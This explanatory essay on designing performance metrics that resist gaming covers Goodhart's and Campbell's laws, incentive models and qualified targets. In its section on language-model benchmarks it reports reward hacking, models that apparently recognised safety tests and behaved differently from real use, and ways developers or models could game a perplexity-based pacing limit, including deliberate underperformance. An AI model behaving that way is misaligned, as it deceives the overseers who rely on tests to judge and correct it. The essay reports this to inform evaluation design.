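# How to Design Metrics That Resist Gaming

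## Metrics, targets and gaming

Organisations describe their performance in numbers, such as a school's test scores or the share of crimes a police force solves. Many also attach pay, funding or promotion to these numbers, hoping that people will work to raise them. People usually do, but the easiest way to raise a number is often something other than the work it is meant to measure. Economists and social scientists have written about this problem for half a century, mostly under the names Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. Designing a metric that resists gaming means choosing what to count and what to reward so that the actions that raise the number are largely the ones that serve its purpose.

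### Terms

The *goal* is what the designer of a scheme wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *metric* is any number that describes performance, whether or not it has consequences. A metric becomes a *target* when people who can change its value are rewarded or penalized for it. A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody measures directly, as a test score stands in for learning. *Gaming* means improving a target's value in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

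The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a case of gaming in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their fee depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that they had delivered what was agreed, because everyone had defined the goal as a higher score on that test. Most observers thought it a scandal, because the goal was to educate children and the score was only a proxy. Gaming also includes employees inflating their AI usage figures because their employer rewards usage, and AI systems collecting training reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

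Whether a number is a metric or a target depends on how it is used. Walden (1994), in *Thoughts on Goals and Metrics*, gave the example of a car's speedometer. The driver reads it and then speeds up or slows down as the road requires, and no reading is good in itself. If a delivery company paid drivers a bonus for average speed, speed would become a target, and the bonus would encourage dangerous driving. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagined a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. The number of questions is useful to the teacher as a private observation. If the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on it, students will ask questions just to be counted. Some of those questions will hold up the lesson, and the count will no longer show who is learning.

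Financial regulation has its own version. Investors look at a bond's rating because it measures the risk of default, and the rating is only a measure, as Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* points out, until somebody uses it to determine capital reserves. (That essay calls the number a "measure" before decisions hang on it and a "metric" afterwards. Usage in this field is not settled.)

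Campbell compared the vote count in Chicago with the census there. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so some people had always had a reason to corrupt the count, while until recently hardly any political decisions had rested on the census figures. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and elections and censuses differ in more than their stakes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stakes. It suggests, though, that safeguards may fail to make up for high stakes.

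### What Goodhart and Campbell wrote

In 1970, Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable relation between incomes, interest rates and the amount of money people held, using a broad definition of money called £M3 that included interest-bearing bank deposits. If the relation was stable, the Bank could control money through interest rates alone and did not need direct limits on lending. The authorities lifted those limits in 1971, partly on that argument. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. £M3 grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. Banks were newly free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again, which adds to £M3 without financing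 any purchase. The relation for M1, a narrower definition of money, held up. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart wrote his law as a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. It holds that any regularity people have found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which had hosted the conference, lists his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), as the first to refer to the law. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described the sentence as a throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

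Campbell's statement may be older. He presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and it was published in print in December 1976. He argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to damage the activity it was meant to track. He called these claims "pessimistic laws" and said they held at least for the United States. He thought they might be universal, since a large literature described similar harm from Soviet production goals. His example of police clearance rates (the proportion of crimes solved) shows both effects. Officers under pressure to raise the rate corrupted the statistic by leaving complaints unrecorded, or recording them only after solving the crime. They also undermined justice by rewarding burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved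 burglaries, so that a man caught in the act did better the more crimes he admitted to, probably including some he had not committed.

The best-known wording came two decades later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She drew on Keith Hoskin, who had worded Goodhart's idea in much the same way a year earlier. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

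The slogan is easier to use than either original but loses something from each. Goodhart was writing about the relation between money and incomes. The measurement of £M3 was still sound, but it had stopped predicting what the Bank cared about, and the Bank had not promised anyone a reward for moving it. Manheim similarly writes that Campbell saw participants exploiting a number, while Goodhart saw an inference fail after the rules changed. The slogan also omits Campbell's second law, about damage to the work itself, and both writers' sense of degree. Goodhart wrote "will tend to", and Campbell wrote "the more... the more", which leaves room for a target that people game a little and that still does some good. Taken literally, the slogan means that a measure fails as soon as somebody makes it a target, in which case no one could design a target that resists gaming.

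Goodhart later added that the authorities respond to a target too, a point both short versions omit. Having announced a target, they want to show success, and may not act when they notice somebody manipulating the result. He therefore thought his law somewhat more general than the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy fail under the new one.

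### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four types by mechanism. Regressional failure comes from selecting on noise. The top scorer among 200 job applicants is able but was probably also lucky on the day. If ability and luck are independent and follow equally wide bell curves, applicants who score 20 points above the average are on average only 10 points above it in ability. Extremal failure occurs when a proxy reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones, so a coach who recruits purely by height ends up with clumsy players. Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a lecturer marks an introductory course more generously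 and the students are no better prepared for the next one. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the adversarial kind is gaming, though people who game a target often use one of the other mechanisms, by pushing the number to an extreme or changing it directly. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that selection on noise is not Goodhart's law. That seems a fair reading of Goodhart, since the relation between the metric and the goal was imperfect from the start and does not collapse. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A designer can respond to noise by measuring more precisely or by expecting less of the winner than the score suggests, though Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice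 of proxy removes the effect completely. More precise measurement may achieve nothing against an adversary, just as an exact count of dead cobras would not have helped the British.

### Three responses to a target

People who face a target can do the work better, as the designer hoped. They can also shift effort from unmeasured work to measured work, or falsify the numbers.

Campbell's examples include both unwelcome responses. The police officers falsified their records by keeping complaints off the books. The staff of a government employment office shifted their effort. When managers judged them by the number of cases they handled, they held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers judged them by the number of people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Soviet factories did something similar. A nail factory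 with a target in tonnes made its largest nails, and one with a target in units made its smallest.

An auditor who compares records with the facts will catch a false entry but will find nothing wrong at the employment office, because every interview took place and every placement was real. Detecting shifted effort requires information about what the target omits, such as how the hardest cases fared, and the organisation may never have collected it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood similarly argued in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) that when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well or one of three other things has happened.

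Shifting effort is not always gaming. If a hospital has neglected long waits and its doctors spend more hours reducing them to meet a waiting-time target, patients may be better off even though some other task gets less attention. Whether the shift serves the goal depends on the value of the work that gets less attention. An invented case with all the values known makes this easier to see.

### An example with figures

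A firm sells year-long service contracts. Its salesperson works 40 hours a week and can either sell carefully or push customers to sign. A careful contract takes 4 hours, because the salesperson finds out what the customer needs, and 90% of such contracts last the year. A pushed contract takes 2 hours, and 40% last. The salesperson finds pushing uncomfortable and would give up $10 per contract to avoid it. A lasting contract is worth $1,000 to the firm, and a cancelled one costs it $300. The firm pays the salesperson $50 for each contract signed.

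| Average week | Careful selling | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | 10 | 20 |
| Contracts that last the year | 9 | 8 |
| Contracts cancelled | 1 | 12 |
| Commission | $500 | $1,000 |
| Discomfort | none | $200 |
| Salesperson's net gain | $500 | $800 |
| Value to the firm, before commission | $8,700 | $4,400 |

Pushing leaves the salesperson $300 better off and the firm $4,300 worse off, before counting the extra $500 the firm pays in commission. Mixing the two methods does not help, because each hour moved from careful selling to pushing gains the salesperson $7.50 and costs the firm $107.50. All 20 signatures are real, but most of the damage comes from cancellations, since the number of lasting contracts falls only from nine to eight.

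Suppose the firm had earlier paid a flat salary and only monitored the number of signatures. Pushing would have been uncomfortable and earned the salesperson no extra money, so a salesperson who put in the hours would have sold carefully. Each signature would then have been worth $870 on average: 90% of $1,000, less 10% of $300. From those records, a manager could reasonably have predicted that 20 signatures a week would be worth $17,400. But once the firm starts paying per signature, the 20 signatures it gets are worth only $4,400. The $870 average was correct when the manager calculated it, but paying per signature made it wrong, much as the Bank of England's relation failed after 1971.

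The discomfort figure represents conscience, professional pride and dislike of the hard sell. If it were $25 a contract, the two methods would leave the salesperson equally well off, and above that careful selling would be the better choice. If all its staff felt that strongly, a firm could pay $50 per signature and never find out that its target was open to gaming. With a mixed staff, scrupulous salespeople would earn $500 a week while their colleagues cleared $800.

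The example omits the firm's reputation and the chance that a manager notices the cancellations and dismisses someone, among other things, but it still raises the questions a designer has to settle. What should the firm count, if signatures are such a poor guide to value? Under what conditions should a signature earn a commission? Who should check whether the contracts are sound, and with what information, given that the salesperson controls the number the firm now relies on? And how much should the firm pay, when each extra dollar per signature increases the reward for pushing by twice as much as the reward for careful work?

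## Measuring what matters

A metric worth rewarding must track the goal, and the things people do to raise it must also serve the goal. Signatures tracked the service firm's income until the firm began paying for them, because the things people then did to get more signatures didn't serve that income.

A metric can fail to track the goal even when nobody has a reason to game it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study that searched medical records for signs of a coming stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, though they make no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, not who had suffered one, so the researchers had largely built a detector of people who use a lot of health care.

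A metric also needs a clear goal to track. Manheim points out that a committee whose members want different things may be unable to find any metric that tracks all their goals. People want schools to produce scholars, employable adults, curious minds and good citizens, and they seldom say which of these should take priority. Manheim thinks using a metric that hides such a conflict is often worse than doing nothing.

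The classroom where questions earn marks shows how the second condition fails. Questions and learning had gone together, presumably because interest in the subject produced both, but marks prompt questions without producing learning. Manheim concludes that a valid metric needs a causal relationship with the goal. Hauser and Katz (1998), in *Metrics*, require only that the actions that raise the metric also raise the outcome, even if the metric itself doesn't cause it. A company can reasonably count its scientists' articles if the work that leads to publishable ideas also leads to profitable ones, even though few research managers would argue that the articles themselves bring in profit, and they may even tip off competitors.

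Manheim's requirement is safer where a designer can meet it. If a clinic's target is the number of children vaccinated, every real vaccination protects a child, whatever the clinic's motive. By contrast, counting scientists' articles works only while they have no easier way to publish than having good ideas.

### The angle between metric and goal

Economists have a simple model of how much harm a poorly matched metric does. It goes back to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie's *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994). Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes any performance measure by its distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the metric and what serves the goal, and its risk, which comes from influences the worker can't control. The effect of distortion is easy to calculate if we leave out risk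 for now.

A worker splits effort among several tasks, and the list e = (e₁, e₂, ...) records how much goes to each. The employer gets value f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + ..., where f₁ is the value of one unit of effort on the first task. The metric is g·e, where g₁ is how much the same unit adds to the metric. Effort costs the worker |e|²/2, half the sum of the squares, so each further unit on a task is harder than the last. The employer pays a salary plus b for each point of the metric.

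The worker chooses e to make b(g·e) − |e|²/2 as large as possible, and the answer is e = bg. Effort goes wherever the metric rewards it, and f has no influence at all. By changing b the employer can get more effort or less, but always in the same proportions. The surplus, which is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, comes to b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. It is largest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). An employer who could direct every unit of effort personally would choose e = f and get |f|²/2. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

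(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. If they point the same way, the best reward achieves the whole possible surplus. If they are at right angles, it achieves nothing.

Suppose a language school values writing and speaking equally but tests only writing, so that f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and cos²θ is one half. Under the best reward, b = 1, a teacher puts one unit of effort into writing and none into speaking, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½. One unit on each skill would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, doubling the surplus. Real teachers would probably teach some speaking anyway because they care about it, and the exact figure of one half depends on a formula for the cost of effort that was chosen for convenience. More generally, a bigger bonus can't correct effort that is going in the wrong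 direction.

### What past data can't settle

Estimating θ from records of how closely the metric and the goal have moved together can be misleading. In the classroom, suppose students can put effort into understanding the material or into padding, meaning questions asked only to raise the count. A unit of effort on understanding produces one question and one unit of learning. A unit of effort on padding produces two questions, so g = (1, 2).

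When students earn nothing for asking questions, nobody pads their count with unnecessary ones. Students differ only in how hard they try to understand, so in the teacher's records the number of questions correlates perfectly with the amount of learning. The teacher can't tell from these records how padding affects learning, because no student has tried it.

| What a unit of padding does to learning | f | Share of surplus under the best reward |
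|---|---|---|
| Adds two units | (1, 2) | 100% |
| Adds nothing | (1, 0) | 20% |
| Costs half a unit, by holding up the class | (1, −½) | 0% |

The records would look the same in all three cases, but in the last one the teacher's best option is to offer no marks for questions. Hauser and Katz make the same point in a footnote, where they say that a firm should want the effect of effort on the metric to correlate with the effect of effort on the outcome, which is different from wanting the metric itself to correlate with the outcome.

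A teacher could check for padding by offering marks to one class and testing what the students learn. An easier method is to list every way of raising the number and consider how each would affect the goal. The people who do the job are the best source for this list because they know the shortcuts.

### Adding measures

If a metric misses part of the goal, a second metric may cover it. The language school could add a speaking test, for which g = (0, 1), and reward both scores. Teachers would then divide their effort as the school wishes, and the share would rise from one half to one. With several metrics, the employer can steer effort in the direction of any weighted mixture of them, and θ becomes the angle between f and the nearest mixture.

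Now suppose teachers can also drill pupils in exam technique, which raises both scores as much as real teaching does but is worth nothing. The three kinds of effort are now writing, speaking and drilling, with f = (1, 1, 0). The writing test is (1, 0, 1) and the speaking test is (0, 1, 1). Rewarding the writing test alone achieves a quarter of the possible surplus. Rewarding both tests achieves a third, and teachers put as much effort into drilling as into writing and speaking combined. Adding the second test doubled the surplus when teachers couldn't drill, but it adds little when drilling raises both scores. A further test, such as an unrehearsed conversation, might help if drilling affected it differently.

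The telephone service centres that Hauser and Katz advised tracked five metrics: the number of rings before an answer, the time callers spent in the queue, calls answered per hour, how often callers were put on hold, and the share of each hour that staff spent connected. All five improved dramatically, but customers were still dissatisfied. Staff were rushing callers, giving whatever answer was most convenient, and avoiding transfers even when they didn't know the answer. A few hung up as soon as they had picked up. Because rushing improved most of the metrics, the set was narrower than it looked.

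The firm then began recording each caller's problem. After six months it found that 23% of calls concerned a problem the same customer had already reported. When it focused on reducing that share, satisfaction finally began to rise and the number of calls fell. Hauser and Katz merged several firms into this one story and had no comparison group, so their account illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Staff could also have gamed the new metric by describing an old complaint in new words, since they entered the problems themselves.

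Organisations often add measures, hoping to make gaming harder. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. They report no results. If the same senior partners judged all seven, a lawyer who was good at pleasing them could do well on every one. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining many metrics into a single score, but a bonus is a single sum, so somebody has to weigh the criteria against one another, whether openly or not. Manheim warns that people respond less to a complicated metric, and that it costs both sides more to run.

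### Losing sight of the goal

The worker in the economists' model knows that the metric and the goal are different, and pursues the metric because it pays. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied *surrogation*, in which managers stop noticing the difference and act as though the measure of a strategy were the strategy itself. In their experiment in *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants paid on a single measure of a strategic aim surrogated more than participants paid on several measures of it. In a second experiment, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), people surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy. Experiments like these are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is in a real company.

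Using several measures may help even where the extra ones barely reduce θ, because a manager who sees three imperfect measures of customer loyalty is less likely to mistake any of them for loyalty itself. Surrogation also weakens a protection the service firm relied on, which was that its scrupulous salespeople disliked pressuring customers. A salesperson who has come to believe that the job is to collect signatures may not feel that discomfort.

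Wells Fargo treated cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term customer relationships. According to Thomas and Uminsky, intense pressure to increase cross-selling, together with an unethical sales culture, led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Surrogation may help explain why managers kept pressing for a higher number. It doesn't explain well why employees opened accounts without customers' consent, since they could hardly have mistaken those accounts for relationships.

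### A fault at Bing

A metric can also rise for the wrong reason without anybody trying to raise it. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues described such a case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A bug in an experiment gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% in that group, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Both numbers were key measures for Bing at the time, so a team rewarded for raising them would have had a reason to keep the bug.

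Kohavi and colleagues found the trouble by splitting the metric into factors:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × number of users.

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. Good search results should reduce queries per session and, over time, increase sessions per user. Suppose a user goes from ten visits a month with two searches each to nine visits with two and a half searches each. Queries rise from 20 to 22.5 even though the user is coming back less often. The paper recommended judging changes by sessions per user. Adding revenue as a second metric would not have revealed the problem, because the bad results raised revenue too.

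### Benchmarks for language models

AI developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and a high score brings attention and customers. A benchmark has *construct validity*, a term from psychology, if it measures the ability it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lacked a clear and agreed definition of it. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. These are needed because two equally able models could easily score 70% and 73% on a 200-question test by chance.

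One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. If MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together to some degree (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske set out both checks in 1959 and warned that tests may agree merely because they share a method. For language models, the shared element might be training data that contains questions from several benchmarks. Scores would then agree closely because of that data rather than reasoning ability, just as drilling raised scores on both of the language school's tests.

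A more direct check compares the test with real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six OpenAI models respect warnings, comparing a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and their success seemed to depend largely on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed its purpose correctly, and in 22.8% of those in which they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the test matched real use only approximately.

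A metric can be valid for one purpose but misleading for another. The test gave a poor estimate of how often the models would ignore a warning in real use. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with higher scores tended to behave better there, so the test still helped somewhat in comparing them.

### Pacing AI by perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that actually came next, so a lower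 value means better prediction.

Pachocki's case rests on the long record of one measure, log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. It has stayed informative over several generations of models, whereas ordinary benchmarks become less informative as models master them. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

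Perplexity, however, measures only the result of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model earns rewards for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made this the first of three objections when he replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an internal Anthropic index.

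| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. Developers have always wanted lower perplexity, and OpenAI's curve comes entirely from models built with that aim. Under a limit, a company close to the line would gain from a worse figure and could easily make its model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite if the test includes one. A company could also halve the probability its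 model gives to every correct token and spread the rest over nonsense. With natural logarithms, that adds 0.69 to the log-perplexity and makes the model at 0.76 look weaker than GPT-3.5, although anyone could recover the full model by removing the nonsense. An auditor would catch both tricks, but it is harder to say whether an unusual choice of training data or a new way of dividing text into tokens counts as gaming.

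The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as a weakness of his measure, and he never suggested using perplexity alone, so the two sides are closer than they may appear. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions look more useful than most, because the trick with nonsense tokens would not lower a finished model's score on hard problems. To lower that score, a company would have to make the model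 fail on purpose or choose a weaker version for the test. But if each company ran all the tests itself, it could attempt several tricks at once. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not name an adjudicator. They would still adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party were in charge, because outsiders would probably notice blatant gaming and the rules could then be improved. They worry more that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit would not slow companies down for long, even if they complied honestly.

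### Late and noisy outcomes

Hauser and Katz give three sensible reasons why managers don't reward the outcome itself, even though all this seems to favour doing so. Outcomes come late, and an employee who may have changed jobs by then will care less about them than the firm does. Outcomes are also uncertain, and a firm can spread its risks over many projects while an employee usually can't. Finally, outcomes depend on other people. The team that designs a car door influences sales of the car, but so do dealers, competitors, the advertising budget and the state of the economy, so the door's share of the credit is tiny.

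Here Baker's two properties pull against each other. Revenue from the car has little distortion and a great deal of risk. The time taken to design the door has little risk, but a team rewarded for speed will avoid a six-month redesign that might be best for the company. Hauser and Katz recommend something in between, such as how well the door satisfies the customer needs that it affects most. The team can influence that directly, and the firm can learn the answer long before the sales figures arrive. (Whether to reward the work itself instead of its results is a separate choice, which depends on how well the designer knows what good work looks like.)

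Bing's preferred metric, sessions per user, had the same drawback. It reflects whether people come back, but it changes slowly, and Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer hardly narrowed the uncertainty around it. A team that needs an answer within two weeks will want a quicker metric. The objection is right that the metric closest to the goal is often not the one to reward. But a quicker metric is a prediction about the slow one, and the bug showed how badly such a prediction can fail, so the slow metric is still worth collecting even if no bonus depends on it.

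## Qualified targets

An employer who can't find a better number to reward can add a condition to the existing one. The service firm could still pay $50 per signature, but only for contracts that customers keep for a year. This is a *qualified target*, which counts results only if they also meet a stated condition, usually on quality.

### Forms of condition

The one-year rule applies to each contract separately, so a cancellation costs the salesperson $50 and doesn't affect the rest of the commission. A *gate* cancels the reward if overall results don't meet a condition. For instance, the firm could pay for every signature but withhold the whole bonus if customers cancel more than 25% of the contracts. The firm could also pay straight away and recover the money later, by deducting it from future pay or demanding it back (a clawback). If it recovers the commission on every cancelled contract,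 the salesperson ends up with the same amount as under the one-year rule but gets it a year sooner.

These forms are common in finance. Motor Finance Online reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has listed several of them among the schemes that may reduce harm to customers, including bonuses that staff lose for failing quality standards and bonuses that the firm defers or claws back. The FCA also expects firms to look for spikes and trends in each person's sales. This arrangement is looser, because a spike may lead a manager to ask questions but doesn't automatically cancel anyone's commission. A second indicator that managers only watch does not strictly qualify the target, though staff who expect awkward questions may behave as if it did.

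### Paired indicators

Management writers usually trace the practice of pairing metrics to Andy Grove, then president of the chipmaker Intel, and his book *High Output Management*, which *Every AI throughput metric needs an instability twin* dates to 1983. In a passage that *Leadership Library* reproduces, Grove compared using an indicator to riding a bicycle, because people tend to steer where they are looking. Managers who start measuring inventory closely will probably reduce it, which is good until stocks run so low that any change in demand causes a shortage. Grove's remedy was to pair indicators so that managers measure "both effect and counter-effect". Brikman (2016), in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove*, quotes him as saying that managers should monitor shortages as well as stock levels, so that a rise in shortages leads them to stop cutting. Grove added that indicators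 of administrative output should be paired with ones that stress the quality of the work.

The investor John Doerr, who had worked at Intel, took up the idea in *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about setting objectives together with a few measurable "key results". Doerr's website, What Matters, gives the example of a racing team that wants faster pit stops. Because a crew that hurries will make mistakes, the team pairs a result for speed with one for errors. The site also retells Doerr's account of the Ford Pinto, for which Ford set firm limits of 2,000 pounds and $2,000 but none for safety. Engineers found in a crash test that a $1 piece of plastic prevented punctures to the fuel tank, and Ford left it out because of the added cost and weight.

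Advice to pair indicators usually doesn't say what should happen when the two conflict. Grove's inventory manager can use judgement because nobody's bonus depends on either number. Once pay is involved, somebody has to decide whether poor quality cancels the reward, reduces it or only prompts a conversation. Cummings, in *Balance Quantity Metrics with Quality Metrics*, recommends pairing and gives an example much like the service firm, a company that signs up many customers and then loses them quickly. The service firm's figures make it possible to work out how much each kind of condition would help.

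### Conditions in the sales example

As before, the salesperson can sign 10 careful contracts a week or 20 pushed ones, and counts $10 of discomfort against each pushed one. Suppose 98% of careful contracts and 80% of pushed ones survive the first 90 days.

| $50 commission paid for | Net gain, all careful | Net gain, all pushed | Best response | Value to the firm, before commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
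| Every signature | $500 | $800 | Push | $4,400 |
| Contracts alive after 90 days | $490 | $600 | Push | $4,400 |
| Contracts alive after a year | $450 | $200 | Sell carefully | $8,700 |
| Every signature, if no more than 25% fail | $500 | −$200 | About 8.2 careful and 3.5 pushed | About $7,940 |

The one-year rule works even on a salesperson who feels no discomfort about pushing, since pushing earns $400 for eight lasting contracts and selling without pushing earns $450 for nine. But the margin is thin. If the salesperson could push a contract through in an hour and three quarters instead of two hours, about nine of the week's 23 contracts would last, and pushing would pay $457. The rule counts a cancelled contract as worth nothing, even though the firm loses $300 on it.

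The 90-day rule fails because it checks too early. Pushing produces twice as many contracts, so it is the better choice unless a much larger share of them has failed by the time of the check. If 98% of careful contracts are still active, pushing remains the better choice until the survival rate of pushed contracts falls below 69%. A firm that chose 90 days to pay its staff promptly would have added paperwork without changing how they sell.

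Under the gate, the salesperson has to keep the failure rate at or below 25%. With c careful and p pushed contracts, the working week requires 4c + 2p = 40, and the gate requires

0.1c + 0.6p ≤ 0.25(c + p),

which simplifies to p ≤ 3c/7. Every hour moved from careful selling to pushing still gains the salesperson $7.50, so the best plan is to keep moving hours until the failure rate reaches exactly 25%. That gives about 8.2 careful contracts and 3.5 pushed ones in an average week, and a net gain of $553. The firm does far better than it did without a condition, but it loses about $760 a week compared with careful selling because the salesperson uses the whole allowance.

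The obvious response is a stricter gate, but chance limits how strict it can be. With a gate at 10%, a salesperson who sold ten careful contracts a week would lose the bonus in about a quarter of all weeks, simply because two or more customers happened to cancel. Judging a whole year's contracts together makes luck matter less. A gate at 15% would then hardly ever catch a careful salesperson, and the best response to it would be worth about $8,470 a week to the firm. (A salesperson aiming for the limit would also leave a small margin for bad luck, which helps the firm a little.)

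### Conditions and weighted sums

The firm could instead include quality in the target. Let M be the quantity and Q the quality. The firm could add a condition, telling people to maximise M subject to Q ≥ q, where q is the lowest acceptable quality. Or it could use a weighted sum, telling them to maximise M + λQ, where λ is the number of units of M that one unit of Q is worth.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls a weighted sum "fully compensatory" because a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on the other. People can trade quality for quantity at any level of quality, always at the rate λ. A condition rules out trades that take quality below q, however many extra signatures they would bring. But quality above q adds nothing to the score, so people have a reason to let it fall to q.

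Suppose the firm pays $50 per signature and deducts a fixed sum for each cancellation. If the deduction is $27, the salesperson earns $476 by pushing all week and $473 by selling carefully. If it is $28, pushing earns $464 and careful selling $472. Raising the deduction by one dollar moves the salesperson from pushing every contract to pushing none, and no fixed deduction gives them a reason to aim for a failure rate of 25%.

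Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty when they train a model to do a task well while meeting some requirement. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tried both approaches on a small classification problem in which the average probability the model gave to one class had to be at least 70%. They tested 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or higher. They then used a method that increases the weight while the model falls short of the requirement and reduces it when the model exceeds the requirement. This method reached 70% for 15 of 20 settings. The resulting model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each attempt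 requires training the model again.

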